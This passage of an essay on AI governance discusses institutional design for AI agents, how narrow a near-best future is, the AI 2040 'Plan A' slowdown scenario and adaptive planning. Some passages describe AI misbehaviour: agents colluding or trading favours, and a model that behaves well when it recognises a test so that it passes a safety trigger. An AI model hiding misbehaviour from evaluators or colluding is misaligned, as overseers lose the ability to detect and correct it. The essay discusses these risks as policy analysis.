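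Törnberg would design institutions to fill the gaps rather than wait to see whether they emerge on their own. He draws seven principles for AI institutions from research on human institutions, and illustrates them with scientific journals in which AI agents write, review and edit the papers.

| Principle | Problem it addresses | Example at a journal |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal contributions | Agents use shared resources without adding to them | Those who want to submit papers must also contribute reviews |
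| Accountable authority | Decision-makers become biased or captured | Editors give reasons, and authors can appeal |
| Separate functions | One job distorts another | The journal judges whether a finding is sound separately from whether it is important |
| Independent perspectives | Agents with the same model share its errors | Reviewers use different models and write before they see each other's reviews |
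| Criticism and correction | Agents build on mistakes | The journal rewards replication and revises its record |
| Human direction | Capable agents pursue the wrong aims | People set the priorities and agents choose the methods |
| Learning and adaptation | Rules have effects nobody intended | Researchers compare different rules and revise them |

Some of these principles could make a badly directed group more dangerous. In July 2026, for example, an independent critic might have told the agents that the check they were trying to defeat didn't exist. Törnberg therefore separates what a group can achieve from whether it serves the purposes people have set, and wants experiments to measure both. He has built a journal, MoltJournal, that applies several of the principles. It shows that people can write such rules into software, but not yet that the rules help.

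Törnberg also points out that informal practice can reshape formal rules. For example, agents that must review papers before they can publish might agree to praise each other's work. A public record of decisions helps people check them, but it may also help agents coordinate in ways nobody authorised. Editors who keep their jobs by scoring well might learn to agree with whoever sets the scores. In each case the institution would change even though its written rules stayed the same.

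Informal practice can also make up for rules that are too crude. Scott noted that workers can nearly halt a factory by following every rule exactly, because production normally relies on their shortcuts. Port agents might get into the habit of letting ships full of ripe fruit jump the queue, and the managers could sensibly make that a rule. If the agents instead let ships jump the queue in return for favours from the shipping lines' agents, the managers would have to forbid it and check that it had stopped.

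## How narrow is the target, and must someone aim at it?

A port's managers can forbid a bad habit among their agents only if they can tell it is bad. For centuries many people, including some of the victims, saw nothing wrong with slavery or the subjection of women. A society that corrected its mistakes one at a time might leave similar wrongs in place because nobody had noticed them. How much this matters depends on how good an outcome people want.

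### Three standards for a good outcome

Someone who only wants humanity to survive would accept many futures, including some miserable ones. Someone who wants a decent life for most people would reject the miserable ones but could still accept a wide variety of laws and customs. Getting close to the best future people could achieve is a much higher standard.

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks people pay too little attention to this higher standard. As an illustration close to his own views, *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the century, and that if it survives, the future will be 10% as good as it could be. The expected value is then 8% of the maximum. Removing every threat to survival would raise it to 10%, while making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large. MacAskill doesn't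 conclude that the second task deserves 36 times the effort, because progress on it is probably much harder.

The 10% is the controversial number. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, defend a low figure by comparing possible futures with a "best feasible" one, which is better than 99.99% of the ways things could go. They call a future mostly great if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one, and a eutopia if it has at least 90%. They measure value with gambles, so a future is worth 0.3 if you would be equally happy with it or with a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. They then ask how many futures would be mostly great in roughly the default case, where nobody makes a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best one.

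### How a wonderful future could lose most of its value

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all extremely happy and free to live almost as they like. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings hardly suffer. Most people would probably call this future mostly great, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think it could still contain an enormous moral mistake.

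They point out that people with very different moral views already think a catastrophe is under way. Opponents of abortion count more than 70 million abortions a year. Cosmopolitans see millions of children dying of easily preventable diseases, and people who care about animals see tens of billions of them living in misery on farms. These people can't all be right about everything, but if any of them is right, most of us are failing to prevent something terrible.

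Future societies would face new decisions, often without a safe option.

| Decision | Possible mistake | Possible mistake in the other direction |
|---|---|---|
| How to treat digital beings | Owners treat them as property, and their lives are much worse than they could be | They get the vote, soon outnumber humans, and distinctively human values disappear |
| What makes a life go well | Society creates blissful beings who never learn or achieve anything | Society pursues achievement and wastes resources that could have produced far more happiness |
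| How many people should live | A small population leaves out countless lives worth living | A huge population has lives of much lower quality |
| Who gets the resources of other stars | Whoever arrives first keeps them, so a few people own nearly everything | Everyone gets an equal share, and many people waste theirs or use it to do harm |

Each of these is a mistake only according to some moral views. The people who made one might also be content, and so have little reason to look for the mistake.

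### Value as a product

A single mistake could matter this much if the value of the future is a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, rather than their sum. Suppose there are ten factors and society scores 0.9 on each. The future is then worth

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35,

or about a third of the maximum, even though society did well on everything. One bad score does more damage. A society that scored 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors would average 0.78, but the product is only 0.02. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to a person who has good health, money and friends but also severe depression.

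In their simple model, each factor is a random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average score is 0.5, but the average product is 1/2⁵, or about 0.03. The table shows how many futures would count as mostly great in this model and under different assumptions.

| How five factors combine | Share of futures that are mostly great |
|---|---|
| Multiplied, and independent of each other | 0.6% |
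| Multiplied, but always equal to each other | 13% |
| Averaged, and independent of each other | 62% |

The choice between multiplying and averaging changes the answer about a hundredfold. Multiplying seems right for some pairs of factors, since a huge population is worth little if everyone in it is barely conscious, but wrong for others, since a free and happy society without much art would still be pretty good. The factors are probably not independent either, because a society that thinks carefully about how it treats animals may also think carefully about digital beings. The model also leaves out futures worse than extinction, because a product of positive numbers is never negative.

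### Moral views that make the target narrow or wide

Some people think that twice as many good lives are always twice as good. On this linear view, value rises in proportion to the resources that people use well. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach in principle, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible. Even filling all those galaxies with ordinary happy people would waste most of their potential if some unfamiliar kind of mind could get far more happiness out of the same energy.

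The linear view implies that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Few people would accept this. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that it can seem fanatical, so they also consider bounded views, on which value has a ceiling.

Suppose that *x* flourishing star systems are worth *x*/(*x* + 1), so that value approaches a ceiling of 1. One system is worth 0.5 and nine are worth 0.9, so humanity could reach eutopia without settling beyond nearby stars. But if the ceiling applies to the whole universe, aliens may already have brought the total close to it. Each star system that humans added would then make a tiny and nearly constant difference. In practice, as on the linear view, people could get most of the value available to them only by settling most of the stars they could reach.

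The ceiling might instead apply only to what humanity adds. Then it matters how we count suffering. Suppose people settle all 10²² stars within reach, and two of these star systems are full of misery. If we apply the formula to the good and the bad separately, the good is worth almost 1 and the bad is worth −2/3. That leaves about 1/3, so the future is not even mostly great. If we subtract the bad from the good before applying the formula, the result is still almost 1.

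Subtracting the bad from the good first makes the target wide, but it has an odd result of its own. A future with a million galaxies of misery, exactly balanced by happiness elsewhere, would be worth nothing, and adding one happy star system would make it mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this implausible and conclude that most plausible views make the target narrow.

This conclusion applies only to people whose preferences fit on a single scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that a moral view can consistently rank any two gambles. Many people would refuse to say how much extinction risk a second galaxy of happy strangers would justify, and for them the question of how narrow the target is may have no answer.

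People unsure which view is right could average the values each view assigns. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on a linear view and 0.8 on each of two bounded views. With equal confidence in all three, it averages 0.53 and barely counts as mostly great. But this method treats the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as equally important on every view, and other ways of averaging give the linear view more influence. The choice of method can decide whether a likely common-sense utopia is better than a gamble with a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia, and it seems a very poor basis for taking that gamble.

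### Flight without a designer

People can still hit a narrow target. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a second essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse, points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aeroplanes are common because engineers tried to build them. Flight also evolved in animals more than once without anyone aiming at it.

Wings evolved because they helped animals to reproduce, and wasps whose young eat caterpillars alive evolved for the same reason. A near-best society could emerge in a similar way only if something consistently rewarded what was morally best, but competition between firms or states mostly rewards growth.

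Self-interest might get us to the target without anyone aiming at it. Hardly anyone in history has tried to make the whole world rich, but it has become much richer, largely because people gained by trading with each other. Forethought expects self-interest to make life much better in future, but not to get it close to the best. People have little selfish reason to create happy lives that don't benefit them, or to improve the lives of digital servants who never complain. Under strict conditions, a competitive market provably leaves no way to make anybody better off without making somebody else worse off, but this is also true of a world in which one person owns nearly everything.

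### Would people come to agree?

If nothing else steered society towards the best outcome, people would have to aim at it. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people will come to hold the right moral view and act on it. People agree about a good deal today, but mainly about things like health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who values bliss and someone who values achievement can both support a new hospital. Once they can design new kinds of mind, each may want to fill the world with completely different beings. Forethought compares them to two people who start walking from the same place and are still close together after ten metres, but could be almost anywhere after a hundred miles.

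The end of legal slavery and the spread of votes for women suggest moral views can improve. But people who grew up with modern values will naturally think history has been moving in the right direction. And many of these improvements came about because the victims protested, went on strike or persuaded others. The chickens people slaughter, about 200 million a day, can't do any of this, and neither can people who will never exist because somebody chose a smaller population.

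AI advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, which might settle a lot of disagreements. But politicians tend to choose advisers who already share their outlook, and voters might choose AI advisers the same way. Greater wealth might make people more generous, since most people want to buy only so much for themselves, but the evidence so far isn't encouraging. Forethought estimates that billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their wealth and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that.

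MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue more generally that if there are objective moral truths, the correct view may seem so strange that most people refuse to act on it. If there are none, they argue, people who start with different values and reflect in different ways have no particular reason to reach the same view. Both parts are plausible, but the second shows only that people won't agree exactly. Rough agreement would be enough if the target is wide, so this argument depends heavily on the previous essay.

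### Trade between people with different values

MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about trade. A millionaire who loves Roman coins can end up with most of the coins that show Julius Caesar, despite owning a tiny share of the world's wealth, because he values them more than other people do. People can also trade for moral reasons. For example, Bob might agree to recycle if Annie stops dropping litter, and both would think the world is better for it.

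Suppose 99% of people want a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, and the other 1% want as many happy lives as possible anywhere. If everyone received an equal share of the 20 billion galaxies and kept it, the minority would get about 1% of what they wanted. But most people in the majority hardly care about distant galaxies. They could trade their shares of those galaxies for the minority's share of the Milky Way, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Groups can also share the same resources. People who value happiness and people who value wisdom could create a society with plenty of both.

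Trade works less well between people who all want unlimited resources. Someone who wants a billion galaxies for monuments to himself will bid against someone who wants them for happy lives. Forethought roughly guesses that altruists would be about ten times as common among people with unlimited wants as in the whole population. If one person in 1,000 were an altruist, altruists might therefore get only about a hundredth of the distant galaxies, and they might disagree about how to use them.

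Threats could do more damage. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to torture large numbers of them unless he pays her. Even if he always pays, he is worse off than if she had never existed. If suffering matters more than happiness, a small number of threats carried out could cancel most of the good in the future. A legal system might prevent this, but MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure that everyone would agree to one or that it would last. They say they haven't studied threats much, which is a serious gap in the hopeful half of their argument.

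Trade also needs many people to have something to trade. If a handful of people controlled everything, there would be less chance that any of them held the right view. Even with power widely spread, a majority could vote to ban something that a minority valued highly. Timing also matters, because people who still want ordinary comforts might give up distant galaxies for little in return, but once they are extremely rich they may want the galaxies too.

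MacAskill once thought the expected value of the future, if humanity survived, was less than 1% of what it could be. After working through these arguments, he raised his estimate to 5–10%. Neither figure is based on data, but the change shows how much depends on whether people with different values can trade.

### A distant target or steady improvement

The most natural objection is that the scale makes excellent futures look poor. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge this problem. If they are right, we should prefer a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction to a guarantee of any one of many wonderful futures. That choice would horrify most parents. A future can have a small fraction of the value of the best possible one and still be far better than anything people have known, so a low score does not necessarily make it a failure.

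People could also accept that the target is narrow and decide not to chase it. Suppose steady improvement would certainly produce a future worth 20% of the best. Aiming for the best might succeed, but failure would leave a future worth 10%. If *p* is the chance of success, aiming is better on average only when

*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) > 0.2,

which means that *p* must be above about 11%. If failure meant a tyranny worth nothing, *p* would have to be above 20%. MacAskill's own pessimism about reaching a near-best future makes the steadier course look better.

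The two strategies often lead to the same choice. Preventing a dictatorship, for example, is good for both the next decade and the distant future. But sometimes they conflict. Letting AI run the hospitals might save many lives now, while the best long-run future might need doctors who can still overrule the AI. If the government delayed the change, some patients would die for the sake of a future that people might never reach or might later reject.

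Aiming at an ideal can also be dangerous because it can tempt people to seize as much power as possible. The temptation arises if they believe that only their own values lead to a good future and that others will never come to share them. Forethought replies that somebody with a billionth of the world's power who increased it a hundredfold would still have very little. Such a person could probably do more good by assuming that people's values will converge, and helping humanity to survive and make good decisions. This is a reasonable answer for most of us, but it is less reassuring about a president or the head of a leading AI company, who starts with far more power.

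### Aiming for a place to decide from

MacAskill agrees that choosing an ideal society now would be a great mistake, because the ideal societies that earlier thinkers imagined have usually looked awful to later generations. He also thinks fixing urgent problems one by one, which the philosopher Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering, gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together. For instance, it doesn't help us decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain time to think.

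MacAskill's alternative, in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), is to aim for a viatopia, a halfway stage from which society is likely to reach a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. He compares the people aiming for it to lost travellers who don't know where they should end up but can still climb a hill to look around. He suggests a viatopia might have plenty of wealth and scientific knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe, and ways to avoid war. People would also have time to reflect on their values and keep many possible futures open.

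In a 2026 interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin asked whether the idea of viatopia was vacuous, since we should fairly obviously get into a position from which we can reach a good future. MacAskill accepted that the idea isn't very substantive and said he meant it as a framework for organising our thinking. According to a summary of the episode, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, he compares viatopia to the Philadelphia convention of 1787, which settled how Americans would make decisions and left room for experiment. In Hayek's terms, people would design the rules and leave the result open.

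Aiming for viatopia gives different advice from piecemeal engineering in some cases. Suppose giving AI systems permanent property rights would prevent a conflict next year. Someone solving one problem at a time might grant the rights immediately. Someone aiming for viatopia would first ask whether a later generation could take the rights back, and might prefer that they expire after ten years unless people renewed them. But AI systems might not trust a promise that expires, so keeping options open could make the conflict more likely.

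MacAskill also wants viatopia to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it. A society that protected open debate this firmly would have made at least one decision that is very hard to reverse. People who believe they already know the right way to live, as many religious people do, might reasonably object that an arrangement built around endless reflection isn't neutral towards them.

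## What would a long-run plan contain, and can planners know enough?

Anyone who wants to keep humanity's options open still has to say who should do what next year, who will check that they did it, and what happens if a large country refuses. The most detailed attempt so far is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters in the United States. It is a year-by-year story in which superintelligence (AI smarter than people in every way) arrives in 2040 instead of about 2030. The forecasters call the story's course of action Plan A.

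*Plan A* is a story about a future that its writers recommend but do not predict. They chose a story because they think most AI proposals fall apart when somebody tries to describe in detail how they would succeed. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the United States makes only good choices in the story, while other countries behave as they plausibly would.

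### Plan A from 2029 to 2040

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes a scenario in which the American president proposes a deal in 2029 and China accepts. Both countries stop training new models but keep using the ones they have. Owners of large data centres declare their chips, and each country sends inspectors to the other's sites. By the end of the year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its AI chips.

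This stage works only if China prefers a tie to a race it might still win. Alexander finds that plausible because China is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. Inspectors must also be able to tell whether a data centre is training a new model or running an old one. Alexander says the devices for this would take one or two years to develop. They would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of a new data centre, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project. The cost is therefore minor, but somebody has to start building the devices before there is a deal to use them in.

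By 2030 most countries have joined a body called the Consortium, and training resumes under four principles. Developers go slowly enough to be confident of safety, publish nearly all their research, let companies in many countries catch up, and keep progress reversible. Each country regulates its own companies and is checked by the others, with no world regulator.

Publishing research is meant to weaken the race, since a company gains little from a better method if its rivals can read about it. But publication could also help somebody find a method so efficient that it doesn't need a large data centre, and counting chips would then no longer work as a control. A reader raises this objection in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement and would restrict publication instead. Another participant replies that if only the American and Chinese governments knew such a method, each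 could use it secretly. Under Plan A, the Consortium tries to slow the search for better methods and rely mostly on more computing power for progress, so the next stage depends on whether it succeeds.

In the scenario, AI rises in steps to the level of the best human experts between 2030 and 2035. AI and robots do about 20% of all work, measured by value, in 2032 and about 85% in 2035. Governments sell permits for computing power and robots, and the United States uses most of the money to pay every adult a citizens' dividend. The dividend starts at $45,000 a year in 2032 and reaches about $1 million by 2035. The share of Americans with jobs falls to between 8% and 17% in the later 2030s, depending on the version of the scenario.

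The dividend depends on extraordinary growth. Paying about 260 million adults $45,000 each would cost $11.7 trillion, more than a third of US GDP in 2025. In the story, the economy grows by about 50% in 2032. Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute seriously doubts that this is realistic. If growth were much slower, fewer people would probably lose their jobs, so a smaller dividend might be enough. The plan would be in difficulty if AI took most jobs but the permits didn't raise much money.

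In 2035 the Consortium stops AI from becoming any more capable. The cap holds only if governments enforce it even though every company and army could gain by exceeding it. Meanwhile, enormous numbers of expert-level AI systems work on alignment. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in a decade, but thinks a billion AI researchers working at 100 times human speed might solve it in a few years.

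Using AI to help make AI trustworthy requires systems that are already trustworthy enough for the work. Plan A partly addresses this by having independently trained systems monitor each other while human and AI testers try to defeat the safeguards. Nate Soares, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, favours a complete halt and thinks people working with AI on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. He still sees some value in trying, because the attempt might convince governments to stop.

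If all goes well, regulators loosen the cap in 2040, developers move carefully towards superintelligence, and people begin a handover to AI. If researchers still haven't solved alignment, the pause can continue indefinitely.

### How long the deal has to last

The deal has to last 11 years, from 2029 to 2040. Its chance of lasting that long would be 57% if it had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, and 31% if the yearly chance were 10%. The main nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia lasted about three decades, but the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme lasted only about two years.

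Progress during the deal could also make its collapse more dangerous. Kokotajlo expects there might be 10 or even 100 times as much computing power by then, which would make a new race much faster. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with wooden towers to study it from.

Plan A's remedy is mutually assured compute destruction. China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, where each country would struggle to defend its data centres from the other. If the deal fails, both lose the computing power they built under it, and neither has to bomb the other's territory. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, Thomas Larsen, the scenario's lead author, thinks building so many data centres makes sense only if rapid progress brings large benefits, verification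 is reliable and the destruction would really happen.

The post *Plan A by AI 2040* replies to the fire analogy that the danger may depend less on the speed of a new race than on how much people have learned about alignment before it starts. This could be true if the deal lasted eight years, but it would be much less reassuring if the deal lasted two. Another post, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, criticizes the plan for lacking a procedure to settle disputes before anyone destroys anything. As in the testing agreement between two developers, a single false alarm could end cooperation, but here much of the world economy would be at stake.

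Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, at first thought Plan A needed too many unlikely things to go right. If success required six independent conditions, each 80% likely, the plan would work only about 26% of the time. He later decided that this reflected how hard the problem was and that the plan was still the best available. The conditions aren't independent, because reliable inspections would make several of the others more likely. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the scenario's six authors, argues that verification and transparency would help even if governments carried out the rest of the plan badly.

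### The other plans

*AI 2040* sketches four alternatives to Plan A. Hamamoto gives these estimates from its supplement. The middle two columns are one author's best guesses, and the last column shows the range across five authors.

| Plan | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
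| B: sabotage China and use the lead for safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C, with domestic regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C, with only a voluntary slowdown by the leading developer | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

If Plan D is what would otherwise happen, Plan A raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by 47 percentage points. A campaign that made Plan A one percentage point more likely would then lower the risk of a takeover by about half a point, which could justify a lot of effort. But the people who designed Plan A also estimated its benefits. Eli Lifland, who made the estimates in the middle columns, says he is "very much not confident" in the precise figures.

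Plan S, the remaining alternative, is to halt frontier development indefinitely. The AI Futures Project thinks it might be better than Plan A, but expects a halt to collapse within a decade or so. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) describe a halt in more detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They would limit the computing power used for training, track AI chips and prohibit dangerous research. They think these measures would be technically sufficient if governments adopted them today, but say the political will doesn't exist.

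Aguirre would also stop much earlier than Plan A. In *Keep The Future Human* he describes AGI as combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and wants developers to build tools that lack at least one of these. A medical system, for example, might excel at diagnosis but be unable to do anything else. He proposes legal caps on computing power of 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations a second for running it, along with strict liability for systems that combine all three properties. People would avoid having to trust a superintelligence in 2040, but they would have to keep resisting the temptation to build one. They would also have to lower the caps as methods became more efficient.

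Predd and colleagues don't choose between these plans. Their two prerequisites, human–AI coexistence and global security, depend on each other, and Plan A shows how this might work in practice. The deal with China gives people time to build institutions for living with AI, while the dividend gives voters a reason to support the deal. If an American government signed the treaty but left most of its citizens without an income, it might soon lose an election to someone who promised to withdraw from the treaty.

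OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, which studies how free societies should adapt to advanced AI, has principles rather than a timetable. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball 2026) lists six. Dean Ball wants individuals to keep their autonomy, even if that means some loss of security and growth, and to answer for any misuse of AI. He would limit collective action to a small class of serious risks, use law to help individuals and small organisations, and leave human institutions in charge of world affairs. He would also require high-stakes actions by AI to be traceable to a responsible person or organisation, but people could still use AI anonymously in many other settings.

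These are Ball's own views, not OpenAI's official position. He acknowledges that the principles conflict, and a list of principles can't settle which one should give way. For example, a captain could reasonably use AI anonymously to complain about a port, while an agent that moves explosives should be traceable. But somebody has to decide what to do about an anonymous captain whose agent reserves every berth for a month. Plan A gives definite answers to far more questions like this, so more of its answers could be wrong.

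### What planners can't know

In 2025 Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argued for a government that mostly reacts to AI. Legislators would wait until they could see actual problems and write rules for those, rather than regulate systems nobody has built. The argument is partly Hayek's point that knowledge is dispersed, and partly that nobody yet has some of the knowledge a plan for 2040 needs.

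Plan A's history partly supports him. The same group's earlier scenario had AI automating AI research in 2027, and the new one moved this to 2030. Kokotajlo now thinks it will probably happen by the end of 2028. The authors also disagree about how likely AI is to take over under Plan C. Larsen and Kokotajlo say about 70%, and Greenblatt says about 20%. They worked on the same scenario for months, so it's unlikely that they disagree because one of them missed an important fact. The team also says in *Additional research for Plan A* that it remains substantially uncertain about secret AI projects.

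Early rules can also preserve mistakes. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required someone to walk in front of steam-powered road vehicles, and a version of the rule applied to motor cars until 1896. A treaty on AI would be harder to change than a British law, because every revision would reopen negotiations. *Plan A by AI 2040* expects the proposed cap on robots to be especially hard to negotiate. A limit based on population would reduce China's lead over the United States, while the United States would object to a limit based on each country's existing number of robots. Countries would also argue over what counts as a robot, and companies would then design machines to fall just outside the definition.

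Karl Popper gave the classic argument for piecemeal engineering over comprehensive plans in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He wanted people to change one institution at a time and learn from the results. A government might introduce a new kind of health insurance, see whom it fails to cover and then amend it. If it rebuilt the whole society at once, so many things would change together that nobody could tell what had caused what. Popper also thought people could agree on which evils were urgent more easily than on an ideal society. He feared that utopian planners would silence critics, because rebuilding a society takes a long time and makes many people miserable in the meantime.

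Charles Lindblom, a political scientist, thought officials already worked in small steps and were mostly right to do so. In the textbook method he described in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), officials rank their values, list every option and choose the best one. In practice, he wrote, they compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one. A ministry worried about port agents might compare human approval of every explosive cargo with approval of only the largest ones, without a theory of the ideal port. If it overlooks the dockers, their union will complain, and the ministry can adjust the rule next year.

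The policy scholar Yehezkel Dror replied in 1964 that muddling through works under three conditions: present policies are mostly satisfactory, new problems resemble old ones, and the means of dealing with them don't change much. Labour law in a stable economy might meet all three. With AGI, the last two could easily fail, and small corrections to existing rules may be little use against a new kind of problem.

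Plan A is less utopian than the schemes Popper attacked. It doesn't prescribe an ideal society, and AI becomes more capable in steps, with time between steps to look for problems. But a deal between the United States and China can't be tried in one town first. In August 2026, within a month of the plan's publication, the AI Futures Project suggested starting with American regulation and expanding it internationally, which would be closer to piecemeal engineering. A critic could call this change evidence that the original plan was wrong. The authors could reply with Eisenhower's saying, which they quote near the start, that plans are worthless but planning is everything.

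The objection about power is harder to answer. Plan A spreads AI among dozens of companies, and publishing research makes it harder for any one company to make a model secretly loyal to itself. Yet the plan also gives a few governments control over who may own chips and robots. In the scenario, the United States gets 35% of both, China gets 20%, and the remaining 45% goes to other countries, mostly nuclear powers and those with data centres or chip factories. Foreigners receive an average dividend of $9,000 in 2035, compared with about $1 million for Americans. The AI Futures Project calls this a concession to political reality and doesn't claim it is fair. Many people would live under this arrangement without having had a real say in it.

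### Too early or too late

Reacting to problems requires the power to do something about them. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. When a technology is new, people can change its course fairly easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing course is slow and expensive. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission on motor cars was especially worried about dust from untarred roads. It could hardly have foreseen suburbs where people have to drive to buy milk, a problem that planners now recognize but would have to move houses to fix.

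A port might face the dilemma with its AI agents. In the first year it could go back to its human staff, but it wouldn't yet know that the agents would start refusing small shipping lines. Ten years later the damage would be obvious, but the port would have turned its old control room into a canteen, and nobody under 40 would know how to schedule a berth.

Like Kulveit and colleagues, Ball himself fears that AI will end the state's need for its people. If it does, voters who wait to see how AI affects their power may have too little left to respond. This weakens the case for purely reactive government, though Ball's principles do seem to allow for some action in advance, such as making AI's high-stakes actions traceable.

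Collingridge's dilemma describes a tendency that has exceptions. Chlorofluorocarbons were in refrigerators and spray cans all over the world when scientists warned in 1974 that they could damage the ozone layer. Yet governments agreed in 1987 to restrict them, partly because industry could make substitutes. The dilemma also doesn't show that early planners will choose well. Collingridge advised favoring decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply. For the port, this might mean paying a few people to keep scheduling berths by hand, even though the agents do it better.

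### Planning for many futures

Adaptive planning starts from similar advice. Planners choose a first step, decide what evidence would make them change course, and agree what they will do if they see it. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND developed a way of testing such plans, now known as robust decision making, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003).

Lempert and colleagues use a computer to try each policy in a very large number of possible futures, and look for one that does fairly well in most of them. They then search for futures in which that policy fails, revise it, and test it again. An ordinary forecaster instead estimates the most likely future and looks for the best policy for it. People who disagree about what will happen can use Lempert and colleagues' method because they don't have to agree on a forecast.

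They measured a policy's regret in a given future, which is the gap between its result and the best result any available policy could have achieved in that future. In the book's main example, about economic growth and the environment, they favoured demanding environmental targets that governments could relax if the cost became too high.

London's flood planners use a similar approach to decide when to replace the Thames Barrier. They monitor the sea level and other indicators, and bring decisions forward if the water rises faster than expected. In 2023 the Environment Agency moved the deadline for raising some of the defences from 2065 to 2050. AI is harder to plan for this way, because it can improve much faster than the sea rises and might behave differently when somebody is measuring it.

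Some policies are useful in so many possible futures that planners can adopt them now. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes getting AI companies to publish more technical information, as OpenAI did for GPT-3 in 2020. Kokotajlo also wants better protection for whistleblowers and work on verification devices before any treaty. Someone who expects AI to develop slowly would lose little from these measures but would see a ten-year pause as a terrible waste.

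### A trigger for slowing AI development

A plan can delay more burdensome measures until a trigger is met. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends setting clear risk thresholds beyond which development must halt, and letting both technical staff and leaders start an emergency pause. Anthropic's difficulty in telling when its old pledge applied shows why a threshold has to be precise.

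Suppose a group of governments makes this rule. Every three months, an independent tester gives each leading developer's newest model 1,000 tasks that the developer has never seen. If the model goes outside its authorised task more than 10 times, the developer must stop training larger models within a month. It may resume after passing two tests in a row.

A model that misbehaves on 0.5% of tasks would do so about five times per test on average, and would exceed 10 by chance about 1% of the time. A model that misbehaves on 2% of tasks would average 20 and pass about 1% of the time. Over 40 tests in ten years, though, a developer whose models always misbehaved on 0.5% of tasks would have about a 40% chance of at least one unnecessary pause. The governments could retest before stopping anything, but this would cause some delay.

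Governments can act much sooner after a failed test if they have agreed on the response in advance. Suppose AI becomes twice as capable, by some measure, every four months and is tested every three. If a problem appears just after one test, it could go undetected for three months until the next. Stopping training could take another month, and AI would be twice as capable by then. If governments first had to negotiate for a year after the failed test, AI would be more than 13 times as capable by the time they acted. They could compensate by setting a much lower threshold, but would then have to stop development on much weaker evidence.

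A worse weakness of the trigger is that a model may behave well when it recognises a test. If a model misbehaves on 2% of real tasks but recognises three quarters of the tests and behaves well in those, its measured misbehaviour rate is only 0.5%, so it passes about 99% of the time. Kokotajlo says the possibility of such hidden failures is a main reason developers can't simply fix problems as they appear.

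Planners can compare the trigger with other policies by scoring each from 0 to 100 in three futures. These scores are invented. "Slow growth plus trigger" means limiting how fast models become more capable and stopping completely if they fail the test.

| Policy | AI behaves well | AI misbehaves visibly | AI hides its misbehaviour | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 100 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
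| Pause now | 70 | 80 | 60 | 30 |
| Trigger only | 95 | 75 | 20 | 40 |
| Slow growth plus trigger | 85 | 80 | 45 | 15 |

For example, if AI hides its misbehaviour, the best policy scores 60 and the trigger alone scores 20, so the trigger alone has a regret of 40. Slow growth plus the trigger is never disastrous and has the smallest maximum regret. If the planners had left out the future with hidden misbehaviour, the trigger alone would have looked best, with a maximum regret of only 5. A real analysis would vary the scores thousands of times, but it would still test policies only against futures that someone thought to include.

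Minimising the largest regret also gives unlikely futures a lot of influence. Someone who gave the three futures chances of 70%, 20% and 10% would expect an average score of 83.5 from the trigger alone and 80 from slow growth plus the trigger. They could sensibly choose the trigger alone if they trusted those probabilities. Someone who thought hidden misbehaviour was much more likely would choose the slower policy, but both people could still support building the test.

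## Can the hard decisions be left to more capable AI?

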